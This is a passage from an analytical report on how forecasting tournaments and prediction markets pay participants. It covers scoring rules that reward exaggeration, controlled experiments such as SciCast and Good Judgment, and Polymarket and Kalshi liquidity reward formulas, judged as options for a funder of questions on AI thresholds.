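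### Hedging by the best forecaster

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that giving the prize to the highest score can reward dishonest forecasts however many questions there are, although organizers often assume that enough questions will make people honest. In one case, the true probability on each question is either 90% or 10%. One forecaster knows which it is, and the others have no information and say 50%. With at least 32 questions, the informed forecaster has a better chance of winning by answering 70% when the truth is 90%, and 30% when it is 10%, than by answering anything close to the truth.

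A forecaster who is better informed than their rivals gains more from a safe lead than from a large one. Suppose there are 32 questions and the informed forecaster knows that the more likely result on each has a 70% chance. Rivals who answer 50% get a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, where lower is better. Honestly answering 70% scores 0.09 when the likelier result happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so the informed forecaster loses if 13 or more questions go the unlikely way, which has a 13% chance. Answering 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36 and loses only if 15 or more go the unlikely way, which has a 3% chance. The best-informed forecaster therefore reports less confidence than they have in order to improve their chance of winning.

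How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. In the 90% case with 32 questions, an honest forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time, so the gain from hedging is tiny and many people wouldn't bother. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters stay roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's answers. People also don't always behave as these models assume. In an experiment with World Cup forecasts, rank prizes did best.

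### Scoring people against the best of their rivals

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the trouble to noise in the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible score for a very good forecast. Their mechanism, WOMAC, replaces the outcome with an estimate of what the best forecasters would have said. For each entrant and each question, the organizer:

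1. sets aside that entrant and that question
2. finds the most accurate of the remaining entrants on the remaining questions, typically the top 5%
3. averages their forecasts on the question set aside
4. scores the entrant by the squared distance from that average.

The forecaster with the lowest total score wins. Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on a 2023 public contest, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions, and on a US government tournament with 304 active forecasters and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores on a sample of questions predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. A funder could apply the method to existing data to find good forecasters to hire.

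The case for using the learned average to pay people is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium if the organizer can score entrants against the true probability. They don't prove this for the learned average, and data from past tournaments can't show how people would have behaved under a different rule.

WOMAC also penalizes an entrant who knows something that the best of the others don't. If one person has good reason to put the running question at 60% and the reference group says 20%, reporting 60% brings a penalty of 0.16 and reporting 20% brings none, whether or not the announcement comes. Srinivasan and colleagues think people are unlikely to start guessing each other's forecasts, because the reference group is chosen for its accuracy on real outcomes. Choosing it this way helps if good forecasters tend to reach the same view,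 but information gain often comes from somebody who disagrees with them.

### When a 10% belief should be reported as 74%

Some platforms used improper scores even before they ranked entrants. Sempere and Lawsen examined the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and CSET-Foretell, which a Georgetown University research center ran. These sites averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores, compared the average with the crowd's, and multiplied the difference by the share of the question's life during which the forecaster had a forecast in place. If a question resolved early, the score could depend entirely on the first few days.

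In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. A forecaster enters *p* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the answer is yes, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it is no, they are two weeks out of 52. Leaving out the comparison with the crowd, which the forecaster can't change, the expected score is:

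0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

Lower scores are better, and the minimum is at *p* = 74%. Reporting 74% instead of an honest 10% cuts the expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. Threshold questions have this structure, because an announcement can resolve an open question as "yes" on any day, while a "no" has to wait for the deadline.

The remedy is to weight each day by the question's scheduled length and count the days after an early resolution as zero. Metaculus, another large forecasting site, does this, and its *Scores FAQ* has an entry on why users can get a small score even when they were right.

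Even a proper scoring rule can fail if forecasters care when they get their reward. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes a best-of-three series that Alice may win after two games. A forecaster who prefers early payoffs gives extra weight to that outcome and overstates Alice's chances. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Foretell forecaster who saw the same incentive in a question about antitrust lawsuits, because a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no would only be scored years later, when the score would probably no longer matter. A tournament can avoid this problem by paying everyone on the same date.

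Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flawed rule. It had raised the problem during an earlier US intelligence forecasting program, but other participants voted against fixing it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper rule.

The public site appears not to have changed. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, still describes multiplying scores by the percentage of "possible days" with an active forecast. Questions about whether something will happen before a date generally close as soon as it happens. If the count of possible days also stops then, as it did in 2021, forecasters still have an incentive to exaggerate.

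CSET-Foretell moved to the University of Maryland and then to the research organization RAND, which ranked forecasters by a relative Brier score until it shut the platform down.

### Keeping information private

In a contest for relative accuracy, explaining a forecast helps rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had no comment. The top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. Those figures don't prove that competition discouraged commenting, since writing comments also takes time. But one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realizing it was better not to share.

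An organizer can require comments, as one tournament on AI progress did, but the comments may add no information. RAND asked for a rationale with every forecast, and its archive lists 183,752 rationales for 200,901 forecasts. The total doesn't show how many rationales contained anything new to other forecasters. In its 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions*, RAND warned people not to paste in lengthy excerpts from news articles or AI tools. RAND also offered rewards for forecasting several times within a set period, which a person could have earned by copying the crowd's forecast each time.

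Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the crowd's forecast, so that forecasters earn more by helping others. The funder has to pay for that score directly, because if the organizer uses it to divide a fixed pool, helping a rival again reduces the helper's share. The funder therefore wouldn't know the total payout in advance.

### How Metaculus divides a pool

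Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its tournament pools with a formula that falls between paying everyone's score and paying only the winner. On each question, a forecaster gets a Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between their logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. Someone who gave 40% to an event that happened, when all the others gave 20%, gets 100 × ln(0.40/0.20) = 69 points. Metaculus averages this over the question's scheduled life and adds up the results for all the questions. Then:

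share of the pool = (own total)² / (sum of all positive totals squared)

Anyone with a negative total gets nothing.

Squaring a forecaster's total score makes risk attractive to people with few points. In a one-question tournament where nine people forecast 20% and one forecasts 19%, the person at 19% wins the whole prize pool if no announcement comes, because nobody else has a positive score.

If a forecaster in a larger tournament has 100 points from other questions and agrees with everyone else that the chance of an announcement is 20%, an honest answer adds nothing and leaves their squared total at 10,000. Answering 0.1%, the lowest figure Metaculus allows, adds 22 points if there is no announcement and loses 530 if there is. That loss would reduce their prize to zero, since prizes can't be negative. On average, the squared total rises to about 11,900, so exaggerating pays 19% more than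 honesty. For a forecaster with 600 points from other questions, the same exaggeration lowers the average squared total by 14%.

That supports Metaculus' description of the rule as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. A good forecaster who earns 20 points per question has 600 points after 30 questions.

It is harder to write independent questions about AI thresholds. If progress is fast, several developers may cross their thresholds in the same year, so a person who gives high probabilities on 30 such questions is making something close to a single bet. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight, which limits their influence but doesn't supply more independent ones. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) predicts that correlation would also hurt the ELF lottery.

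The formula strongly rewards forecasting early and on every question. A skipped question scores zero, as does the time before a person's first forecast. A forecaster with half as many points as another wins a quarter as much money. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives a Metaculus example with a $1,000 pool and 30 questions. An excellent forecaster totals 1,200 points and wins $762. An equally skilled one who joins halfway through gets 600 points and $190. A good forecaster gets 300 points and $48, and two poor forecasters get nothing.

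A specialist would do badly in that tournament. Suppose an expert on computer security answers only the cyber question and gives a 54% probability to the outcome that occurs, when the other forecasters gave it 20%. That forecast earns about 100 points, or roughly $5 of the pool. Metaculus no longer pays prizes under $50, so the expert would get nothing, even though the forecast may have been the most useful one in the tournament.

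Metaculus chose to square forecasters' scores after testing several formulas on its past tournaments. According to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, squaring would have given the top forecaster 21% of the prize pool on average, and the top ten 73%. Under the previous formula, a single user sometimes took more than 90%, which discouraged people who fell behind early.

People can still earn points without contributing anything. The crowd's median usually has a positive Peer score, so a person who copies it can expect one too. Metaculus counters this by hiding the median at the start of many tournament questions. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster can also register extra accounts and forecast badly with them to make the main account look better by comparison. The extra accounts lose no money because negative totals pay zero, whereas under Hanson's rule each would lose money.

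### Paying for a forecast made in January

An organizer's choice of which day's forecasts to score matters as much as the scoring formula. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, announced on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a $10,000 pool and covers politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Only forecasts in place at the end of 17 January count toward the prizes. People can keep updating all year, but later forecasts affect only Metaculus's leaderboards. The contest also paid $3,000 to ten readers for the best questions, so its money went to good questions and one round of forecasts.

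If an entrant found strong evidence in March that a developer was close to a threshold, revising their forecast would earn them nothing from the pool. For the rest of the year, the public forecast depends on people who update it for points or out of interest. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, whose forecasting prize uses time-averaged scores, so entrants there still gain by updating.

The snapshot does have one advantage over a subsidized market, which is that it pays nothing for being the first to read an announcement. Such payments made up much of the expected payout in the market example. A funder who wanted warnings throughout the year could keep that advantage by taking a snapshot every month and awarding a separate prize for each. Split over twelve months, the same $10,000 would leave $833 a month to reward everybody's research.

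## Controlled experiments on paying forecasters

In theory, people will do whatever a payment rewards, which may not be accurate forecasting. Several research teams have tested this by paying students, volunteers or online workers in different ways. The most useful experiments for a funder measured activity and accuracy separately, because the two often did not change together.

### Paying people to turn up

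George Mason University's *SciCast Annual Report* (2015) covers four experiments on SciCast, a prediction market about science and technology that the university ran with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Traders used Hanson's automated market maker to bet points instead of money, and could choose among about 600 open questions.

For four weeks in May and June 2014, SciCast's organizers rewarded participation with gift cards. Every Tuesday and Friday, they drew 60 of that day's forecasts and comments at random, and each one won its author a $25 Amazon card, up to $575 per person. *SciCast Pays Out Big!*, a blog post announcing the experiment, reported that the site had averaged fewer than 60 forecasts and comments a day. Unless activity rose, almost every forecast or comment posted on those days would earn $25, regardless of quality.

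Activity jumped on the card days. Past winners responded most, and their extra activity on days with cards explained 31% of the variation in daily activity across this experiment and the next. Accuracy hardly changed. George Mason University concluded that the cards raised activity "without hurting accuracy", but the result would be the same if the extra forecasts added no information. People also knew the schedule, so some of the jump may have come from saving Monday's forecasts for Tuesday.

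A random draw also pays good and bad forecasters the same amount per forecast. On SciCast, the 200 top-ranked traders added an average of 0.0084 bits of information per trade (one bit is the information in a fair coin flip). Everyone else's trades, on average, made the forecasts slightly worse. The comparison is partly circular, because traders rise in the ranking by adding information, but it suggests that much of the money spent on activity pays for trades that don't improve the forecasts.

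In July and August 2014, the organizers tried to reward accuracy in another four-week experiment. Every Thursday they gave out 80 cards by lottery, and a trade had a better chance of winning if it agreed with a later market price. They used the next day's price for 20 of the cards and the price at the end of the experiment for the other 60. Most SciCast questions took months to resolve, so a well-informed trade could easily look wrong after a day or a few weeks. The university found no effect on accuracy and described the cards as "arguably mostly rewards for activity".

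Peer prediction, a more elaborate way to pay people before anyone knows the outcome, rewards forecasters for agreeing with each other. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested a version in which a forecaster gains when their forecast matches another forecaster's on the same question and loses when the two match on different questions. Someone who answers 80% to everything therefore gains nothing on average, because their forecasts match other people's as often on different questions as on the same one.

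The experiment ran for seven days in October 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In it, 891 workers forecast 18 questions about sports, politics, the economy and entertainment. They worked under four pay rules, which all offered the same average bonus of about four cents per question per day:

- payment by Brier score at the end of the week
- daily payment by peer prediction
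- half of each
- payment by Brier score, plus a daily message showing which quarter of the peer-prediction ranking the worker was in

Both groups that earned daily peer-prediction money came back more often, updated their forecasts more often and made larger changes than the group paid only by Brier score. The group that got the ranking message came back less often than the Brier-score group, which got a daily reminder to update its forecasts.

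Higher engagement did not bring higher accuracy. The two groups whose pay depended entirely on outcomes made the best forecasts on easy questions and on questions where news kept arriving. Their lead was statistically significant with some methods of combining the forecasts. Every group had the same total budget, so paying for agreement left less money to reward accuracy. Like WOMAC, peer prediction can penalize a person who knows something the others don't.

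Mandal and colleagues expect the ranking messages to improve accuracy in longer contests by keeping people engaged, but their week-long experiment was too short to test that. Their clearest evidence that the messages increased engagement comes from the 75 workers who updated most, so they selected people by the behavior they were trying to explain.

### Paying for accuracy over four months

From November 2014 to March 2015, SciCast paid only for accuracy, and paid much more. The 15 most accurate traders each received $2,250 to spend at Amazon, and the next 135 each received $225. George Mason University's report on the results lists the same prizes, which add up to $64,125, although the organizers had advertised a total of $86,000.

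The organizers randomly split 366 of the open questions into two sets. Trades on one set counted toward the prizes in the first and third months, and trades on the other counted in the second and fourth. The organizers could therefore compare questions that were eligible for prizes with similar questions that weren't, and compare each question's eligible months with its ineligible ones.

People traded about three times as often on a question when it was eligible. The university measured how much closer each trade moved the forecast to the eventual answer, and estimated that a trade on an eligible question carried, on average, 15 times as much information. Multiplying the two gives about 40 times as much information per question per day.

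This is the best experimental evidence that paying for accuracy can buy information, because the improvement per trade was highly significant and doesn't depend on counting trades. But the figure of 40 is probably much too high. A few SciCast trades moved forecasts enormously, so the analysts took the cube root of each trade's information gain, averaged the cube roots and converted the averages back.

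That method gives far more credit to steady small gains than to rare large ones. Suppose each trade in one group of ten adds 0.1 bits, while in another group of ten, one trade adds a whole bit and the rest add nothing. Both groups add one bit in total, but under this method the first group counts as 100 times more informative. Before the conversion, the average for eligible trades was about 2.5 times the average for ineligible ones.

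Switching eligibility each month may also have exaggerated the difference. A trader who learned something about an ineligible question late in the month had a reason to wait to trade until the question became eligible. The prizes would have moved information from an unpaid month to a paid one, making the unpaid month look worse and the paid month look better without adding any information overall.

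The organizers excluded some questions from the contest because they were unlikely to resolve by April 2015. These questions attracted only about an eighth as many trades per day as eligible ones, but by the same calculation they produced more than twice as much information per day. The university trusts this comparison less, because there were few such questions and they differed from the others in unknown ways. It suggests that people traded on them only when there was substantial news.

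The results look better when measured by Brier score. Forecasts on contest questions scored better than forecasts on other questions and better than SciCast's average before the contest. However, neither comparison was randomized, and questions about to resolve are often easier to forecast.

A final contest in April and May 2015 offered $16,000 for accuracy to people who made at least a quarter of their trades on conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of the chance of one event if another happens. Conditional forecasts rose from 7 a day to 67, and total trades from 82 to 137. The organizers also wanted traders to record links between related questions, and new links rose from about one every two days to eight a day. But at the end, the strongest link in the market joined two accidental copies of the same question.

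### Losing on purpose

George Mason University disqualified 14 accounts for cheating in the four-month contest, including six that were among the leaders. Usually, one account bought heavily into a very unlikely outcome, and a partner account immediately traded the price back to where it had been. The partner could gain several hundred points from each trade.

With real money at stake, the first account's losses would have cancelled out the partner's gains. But SciCast accounts were free and could be anonymous, and finishing last carried no penalty.

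Some honest traders also profited from the scheme by running programs that looked for wild trades and reversed them, often before the cheat's partner could. These programs did very well in the contest and earned a "non-trivial" share of their points this way, so some of the prize money probably rewarded people for repairing damage the prizes had encouraged.

Obvious cheating stopped after the organizers publicly disqualified the first pair. They had less success with people who might be running several accounts more discreetly, and admitted they could almost never be certain. Their advice for future cash contests includes asking entrants for their names, so that cheats risk their reputations.

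### Paying by rank or by results

SciCast's contest offered only rank prizes, so it can't show whether another way of paying for accuracy would have worked better. *Predictive Power of Markets* (Luckner, 2008) describes an experiment that compared ways of paying for accuracy during the 2006 soccer World Cup. Sixty students at the University of Karlsruhe traded on the last 20 matches, using an order book. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with its own market. Payments averaged €50 per person in every group.

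| How the group was paid | Trades | Matches with no trades | Matches where the favorite was right | Average price of the correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 each | 1,520 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 41 |
| €500, €300 and €200 for the top three | 962 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 52 |
| In proportion to account value | 1,319 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 27 |

A contract on the correct result paid 100, so higher prices in the last column are better. The "favorite" is the result with the highest price before the match.

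The group paid rank prizes did best on every measure of accuracy. It also traded least, though the differences in trading could easily have been chance. Luckner had expected payment by account value to produce the best forecasts and rank prizes the second best. That order was consistent with an earlier review of 131 laboratory experiments, which found that paying per unit of output was more likely to improve performance than a tournament, and a tournament more likely than fixed pay.

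Luckner's explanation is that most of the students disliked risk. Fifty of them took a separate test with a series of gambles, and nearly three-quarters made cautious choices. Students paid by account value could lose some of their €50 on any trade, so they wouldn't pay much for a contract. Students competing for €500 had to take risks to have any chance of winning.

The prices support this explanation. Each match had three possible results (a win for either team or a draw), so the prices of the three contracts should have added up to about 100. They did in the other two markets, but they added up to only 53 in the market that paid traders by account value. Buying all three contracts at those prices would have guaranteed a profit, but the order book never had enough offers at the same time for a trader to do so.

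So the result is partly due to the order book. Hanson's market maker always keeps the prices of the possible outcomes adding up to 100%, so it would have prevented this error. Cautious traders might still have moved its forecasts too little.

Rank prizes may also have helped by making cautious students bolder. In theory, such prizes encourage exaggeration, and the students competing for them did trade more contracts at high prices. Among cautious people, this could bring prices closer to the truth, but the benefit wouldn't extend to traders who aren't cautious. Luckner warns that traders in public real-money markets may enjoy risk, in which case payment by results could work much better than it did here.

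The sample is also very small. Luckner reports one significant difference between the groups' success rates, with nine correct favorites under rank prizes and four under payment by account value. The reported p-value is 0.024, but an ordinary chi-squared test on those two counts gives about 0.09. Traders in the same market influence each other, so 20 students in one market are closer to a single trial of a pay rule than to 20 trials.

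### Changing the market and leaving the pay alone

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared Hanson's market maker with an order book in a much larger experiment. The experiment was part of the Good Judgment Project, a research team's entry in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned 664 forecasters to the order book and 679 to the market maker, and both groups traded play money on the same 147 questions. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in the season earned a $250 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy.

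The two markets were about equally busy. The median question had 80 traders on the order book and 74 with the market maker, and both markets averaged about 300 orders per question. But the market maker's forecasts were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the order book (p = 0.024). Those scores are on a 0-to-2 scale, so the difference equals about 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale used in earlier sections. A funder comparing only the numbers of traders and orders would have had no reason to prefer either market.

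The market maker's advantage tended to be larger on questions with few traders, as Hanson had predicted, although the correlation was weak (0.17). The advantage was also larger early in a question's life and had nearly disappeared by the time the question resolved. Both patterns would favor using a market maker to get early warning on an obscure threshold question. However, when Atanasov and colleagues measured time in days remaining, rather than as a share of the question's life, they found no significant change in the advantage.

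The experiment doesn't show what the extra accuracy would cost. The market maker lost play money, and the forecasters' gift certificates didn't depend on their profits. A funder would have to cover real losses, which might attract different traders.

In the next season, the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice between markets and polls. A market restricted to people who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season had a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.215 for a market of ordinary forecasters more than three times its size. The difference between markets and polls was much smaller and wasn't significant.

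A contest could therefore be worth paying for to find good forecasters, even if its prizes didn't improve their forecasts. But one season's ranking only weakly predicts the next. Among forecasters outside the elite, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.20 in markets and 0.38 in polls. Leaving out the elite probably lowers both figures, since it removes the people who did best.

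### A simulated market that pays per report

Funders can also pay someone to gather evidence for the traders. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market that works this way. They pre-registered the study by writing down their hypotheses and comparisons before running it.

Each simulated world has up to 60 contracts on whether a particular dataset will come out within 12 days. One budget has to cover a monitor that looks for news, a market maker, and reviewers who decide how each contract resolves. Other outlets often repeat a piece of news, and the repeats add no information.

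In one version, the monitor earns money for every report it posts, so it also posts repeats. In another, it earns money only for new evidence. Paying per report raised wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, because the reviewers used up their time on repeats. The number rose in 34 of the 40 worlds.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds "largely by construction". They wrote rules that made repeats profitable and made reviewers waste time on them, so errors were bound to increase. The simulation shows the size of the effect under those rules, but it is not evidence that the rules describe real monitors and reviewers.

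Paying for new evidence also raised the simulation's overall score by less than the drop in errors alone would have. The score adds up the improvements in the forecasts and subtracts half a point for every wrongly settled contract. Avoiding 1.4 of these errors per world should have added about 0.7 points, but the score rose only from 2.62 to 2.71. So the total improvement in the forecasts must have been about 0.6 points smaller, either because the market covered fewer contracts or because it improved each forecast less.

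Those 40 worlds used simple programmed traders. In a smaller test with six worlds and 180 contracts, Anthropic's Claude models Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 read the news and estimated the probabilities. The programmed weak traders had treated each repeat as fresh evidence, but the Claude models mostly didn't. Adding the repeats changed Sonnet's Brier score from 0.139 to 0.145 and Haiku's from 0.151 to 0.150. Neither model played the monitor, so the test can't show whether an AI agent paid per report would pad its output.

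Chen and colleagues also compared continuous trading with a rule that collects orders and executes them together at one price, which removes the advantage of being fast. With programmed agents, the rule turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models replaced the programmed agents, the rule slightly reduced slow traders' profits, because the models' forecasts were more moderate and they no longer traded far ahead of everyone else.

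Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their results, but it doesn't make a simulation's assumptions about behavior true. A funder can't learn from a simulation how often a real contractor would repost old news, or whether a real reviewer would notice.

A simulation can still expose a mistake in reasoning. Chen and colleagues expected that planning the monitor's and reviewers' work together would become more valuable as evidence became more useful for settling contracts, but in their simulations the benefit disappeared. They also found that the value of a subsidy depended on which improvements the market already had. Ideal liquidity added 0.37 points when it was the first improvement and nothing when it was the last, while better information added 0.09 points when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. Testing either one alone could therefore give a badly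 wrong estimate of its value.

### Questions that outlast the experiment

The experiments with people support paying for accuracy over paying for participation. They also give some reason to choose an automated market maker over an order book for questions with little trading. They don't settle whether to spend the money on a market maker's losses or on a prize pool. None of them paid traders real money for their profits under Hanson's rule, and the only one that compared rank prizes with payment by results had 20 students in each group.

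All of these experiments also had much shorter forecasting periods than a typical threshold question. The World Cup markets opened two days before each match, and the Mechanical Turk experiment lasted a week. The median question in the Good Judgment tournament ran for 82 days. SciCast's longest contest lasted four months, and its organizers excluded questions unlikely to resolve soon after it ended. The running question has more than a year left.

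A funder who doesn't want to make forecasters wait that long might copy SciCast, which scored unresolved questions by the market price on the contest's last day. Suppose a trader moves the running question from 20% to 35%, with *b* set at 1,000 points. If others push the price back to 20% by the last day, the trader loses 54 points, even if 35% was the right probability. If nobody else trades, the price stays at 35% and the trader gains 61 points, even if 35% was a guess.

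Moving the price to 90% would earn the trader even more, 1,146 points, if the price stayed there. George Mason University acknowledges that traders can manipulate scores on unresolved questions in the short term. On a busy question, somebody would probably reverse the move and earn the points, but nobody may be watching an obscure threshold question. Paying only on the outcome avoids the problem, but forecasters might then have to wait until 2028 for their money, and none of these experiments tested how many would forecast on those terms.

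## Liquidity rewards: what the rules pay for and what trading records show

Exchanges pay liquidity rewards for standing offers on an ongoing basis, so nobody has to wait until 2028 to get paid. Outsiders can fund the rewards. *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program*, an early description of the scheme, identifies the funder as UMA DAO, the organization behind the voting system that resolves Polymarket's questions. Polymarket's current rules, *Liquidity Rewards*, still list "sponsored" rewards separately from the exchange's own.

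### How the exchanges score an offer

Anyone whose offers meet a market's terms takes part in Polymarket's program automatically. The terms are a daily reward pool, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint. Once a minute, at a random moment, the exchange scores each qualifying offer:

score = size × ((*v* − *s*) / *v*)²

Here *v* is the maximum distance from the midpoint and *s* is the offer's actual distance, both in cents. If the maximum is 3 cents, an offer 2 cents from the midpoint scores 0.11 per contract and an offer 1 cent away scores 0.44, four times as much.

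Polymarket totals each trader's scores for offers to buy and offers to sell separately, and counts the lower total. If the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, a trader with offers on only one side still earns a reduced score. In spring 2026, this was one third of the full score, according to an earlier version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*. Below 10 cents or above 90, one-sided offers earn nothing. At the end of the day, the exchange divides the pool in proportion to everyone's scores and pays any share of at least $1.

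Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program is open to most of the exchange's US members and runs until 1 January 2027. Kalshi checks the order book every second. For each market it sets a Target Size of between 100 and 20,000 contracts, and it scores the best-priced offers on each side until they add up to that size. Offers at the best price get full credit. Each price step away from it multiplies the credit by a Discount Factor, so with a factor of 0.5, an offer one step away gets half credit and an offer two steps away gets a quarter. With a factor of 1, all scored offers get full credit regardless of price.

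Kalshi splits its reward pool equally between offers to buy and offers to sell. It doesn't count any second in which either side falls short of the Target Size, and it reduces the day's payout accordingly.

Kalshi pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day in liquidity rewards. Polymarket's budgets vary more and follow its commercial interests. In April 2026, Polymarket set aside more than $5 million for sports and esports, including $24,000 for each Champions League quarterfinal and $25 for a Test cricket match. In August it added $1 million for cryptocurrency contracts lasting five minutes to four hours. A funder that wants rewards for markets on AI thresholds would probably have to pay for them itself.

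### One day's pay for two traders

Suppose a funder puts up $100 a day for the running question on Polymarket, with a maximum distance of 3.5 cents and a minimum order of 200 contracts. 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026) lists those terms for a contract on whether the Iranian regime would fall by the end of May. The midpoint on the running question is 20 cents.

One trader, the quoter, has done no research and uses software to offer to buy 500 contracts at 19 cents and sell 500 at 21. Each offer is one cent from the midpoint and scores 500 × (2.5/3.5)² = 255, which is also the quoter's overall score.

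Another trader, a researcher, has spent $500 investigating and puts the chance of an announcement at 35%. Selling at 21 cents would lose money on average, so the researcher only offers to buy 500 contracts at 19 cents. That offer also scores 255, but Polymarket divides the score by three because the offer is one-sided, leaving 85.

If both leave their offers in place all day and nobody trades, the quoter gets $75 and the researcher gets $25. Kalshi's formula would give the same split if the Target Size were 500 contracts and both buying offers qualified, because the quoter has half of the buying side and all of the selling side. Polymarket would have paid the researcher nothing if the market had been at 3 cents.

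A trader can earn liquidity rewards without having an opinion about AI. The program *polymarket-sports-mm*, available on PyPI, posts offers on both sides of sports markets to collect Polymarket's rewards, and its description explains how to raise the score by moving the offers closer to the midpoint.

Splitting the offers among several accounts doesn't help the quoter, because the score is proportional to size. Putting the buying offer in one account and the selling offer in another would lower the score, because each account would be one-sided.

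### From more offers to a better forecast

A funder hopes that the reward will attract offers, that those offers will make it worthwhile for informed people to do research and trade, and that their trades will make the price more accurate. If this happens, the informed traders' profit would come mostly from the people who posted the offers.

The researcher can buy the quoter's 500 contracts at 21 cents and expect to make $70. Suppose the quoter raises both offers by one cent after each sale of 500 contracts. The researcher keeps buying at 22 cents, 23 cents and so on up to 34. The researcher's total expected profit is then $525, which covers the research, and the price ends close to 35 cents. Hanson's market maker behaves roughly this way with *b* = $8,200, since it also sells about 500 contracts for each one-cent rise when the price is near 20 cents.

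Unlike Hanson's market maker, the quoter can stop selling. If the researcher is right, the quoter's expected loss on those trades is $525, or seven days of rewards. After the second or third large purchase, a sensible quoter will suspect that the buyer knows something and cancel the offers. The researcher then has a small profit, and the price stops well short of 35 cents.

Competition can make the order book deeper. The quoter ties up $490, enough to buy 500 contracts and cover the largest possible loss on selling another 500, and earns $75 a day. That return would attract other traders. If ten identical quoters shared the pool, each would earn a little under $10 a day, and the researcher could buy 5,000 contracts at 21 cents for an expected profit of $700. The funder can't know in advance how many quoters will join, because that depends on how much they fear trading against someone better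 informed. On a question about a developer's own announcement, they might reasonably fear the developer's employees.

The cost is easier to predict. A reward pool of $100 a day until the end of 2027 would cost about $39,000, whether or not anyone did any research. Hanson's market maker with *b* = $8,200 could lose at most $13,200.

The rewards can buy very little liquidity if only one trader posts offers. Polymarket divides each trader's score by the total, so a lone trader gets the whole pool, however low the score. That trader would earn the full $100 by offering to buy 200 contracts at 17 cents and sell 200 at 23. Under the published formula, those offers would need to be in place for only one of the day's 1,440 samples. Kalshi's Target Size and its reduced payouts for missing offers prevent this, provided Kalshi sets the Target Size high enough.

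A trader who is the only one quoting also chooses the midpoint. Offers to buy at 37 cents and sell at 43 would earn the same $100, and the website would show a 40% chance of an announcement. Other traders would quickly trade against an absurd price on a busy market, but on an obscure question the funder could end up paying to publish one person's guess.

### When news arrives

Suppose the developer announces that its model has reached the threshold while the quoter is still offering 500 contracts at 21 cents. Someone buys them, the price goes to 99 cents, and the quoter loses $390. Cancelling both offers for ten minutes would have cost about 52 cents in rewards. If every trader on Polymarket cancels at the same time, they lose no rewards, because the exchange divides the full pool according to scores from the rest of the day.

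Quoters therefore have a strong reason to withdraw their offers when they expect news or their software detects it. This partly solves a problem with Hanson's market maker, which would pay thousands of dollars to the first person to read an announcement. If quoters have already withdrawn, that person has no offers to trade against and earns nothing.

Withdrawal does more harm when the news needs interpreting. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" having reached a threshold, a specialist who understands the test results might have the most to contribute. If the order book is empty, the specialist has nobody to trade with and readers have no meaningful midpoint to consult.

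*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes a way to study whether professional trading firms and rewards could narrow spreads on average while slower traders benefit least when news breaks. Dalen illustrates the method with 320 simulated markets and describes the simulation's patterns as "designed rather than discovered". They show what a study could measure but are not evidence about real exchanges.

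A funder could instead pay traders to stay in the market. Kalshi has a separate market-maker program that pays participants only if they continuously offer to buy and sell during specified hours, with a maximum spread and a minimum size. Including announcement days in those hours would make the program more useful but also more expensive, since traders would want compensation for the likely losses.

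The terms of liquidity rewards would probably have to be public. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) summarizes guidance from the US derivatives regulator, which tells exchanges to avoid hidden, one-off or preferential arrangements. That would make it hard to quietly pay one well-chosen specialist to keep a market open.

### Contracts that cost a few cents

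Polymarket measures an offer's distance from the midpoint in cents, which makes its reward terms loose for unlikely events. The contract on the Iranian regime was trading at 2.75 cents, and offers could be up to 3.5 cents from the midpoint. Offers to buy at 0.1 cents and sell at 5.4 cents would both have qualified. A researcher who found that the event was nearly twice as likely as the price implied would have had nothing to gain from buying at 5.4 cents.

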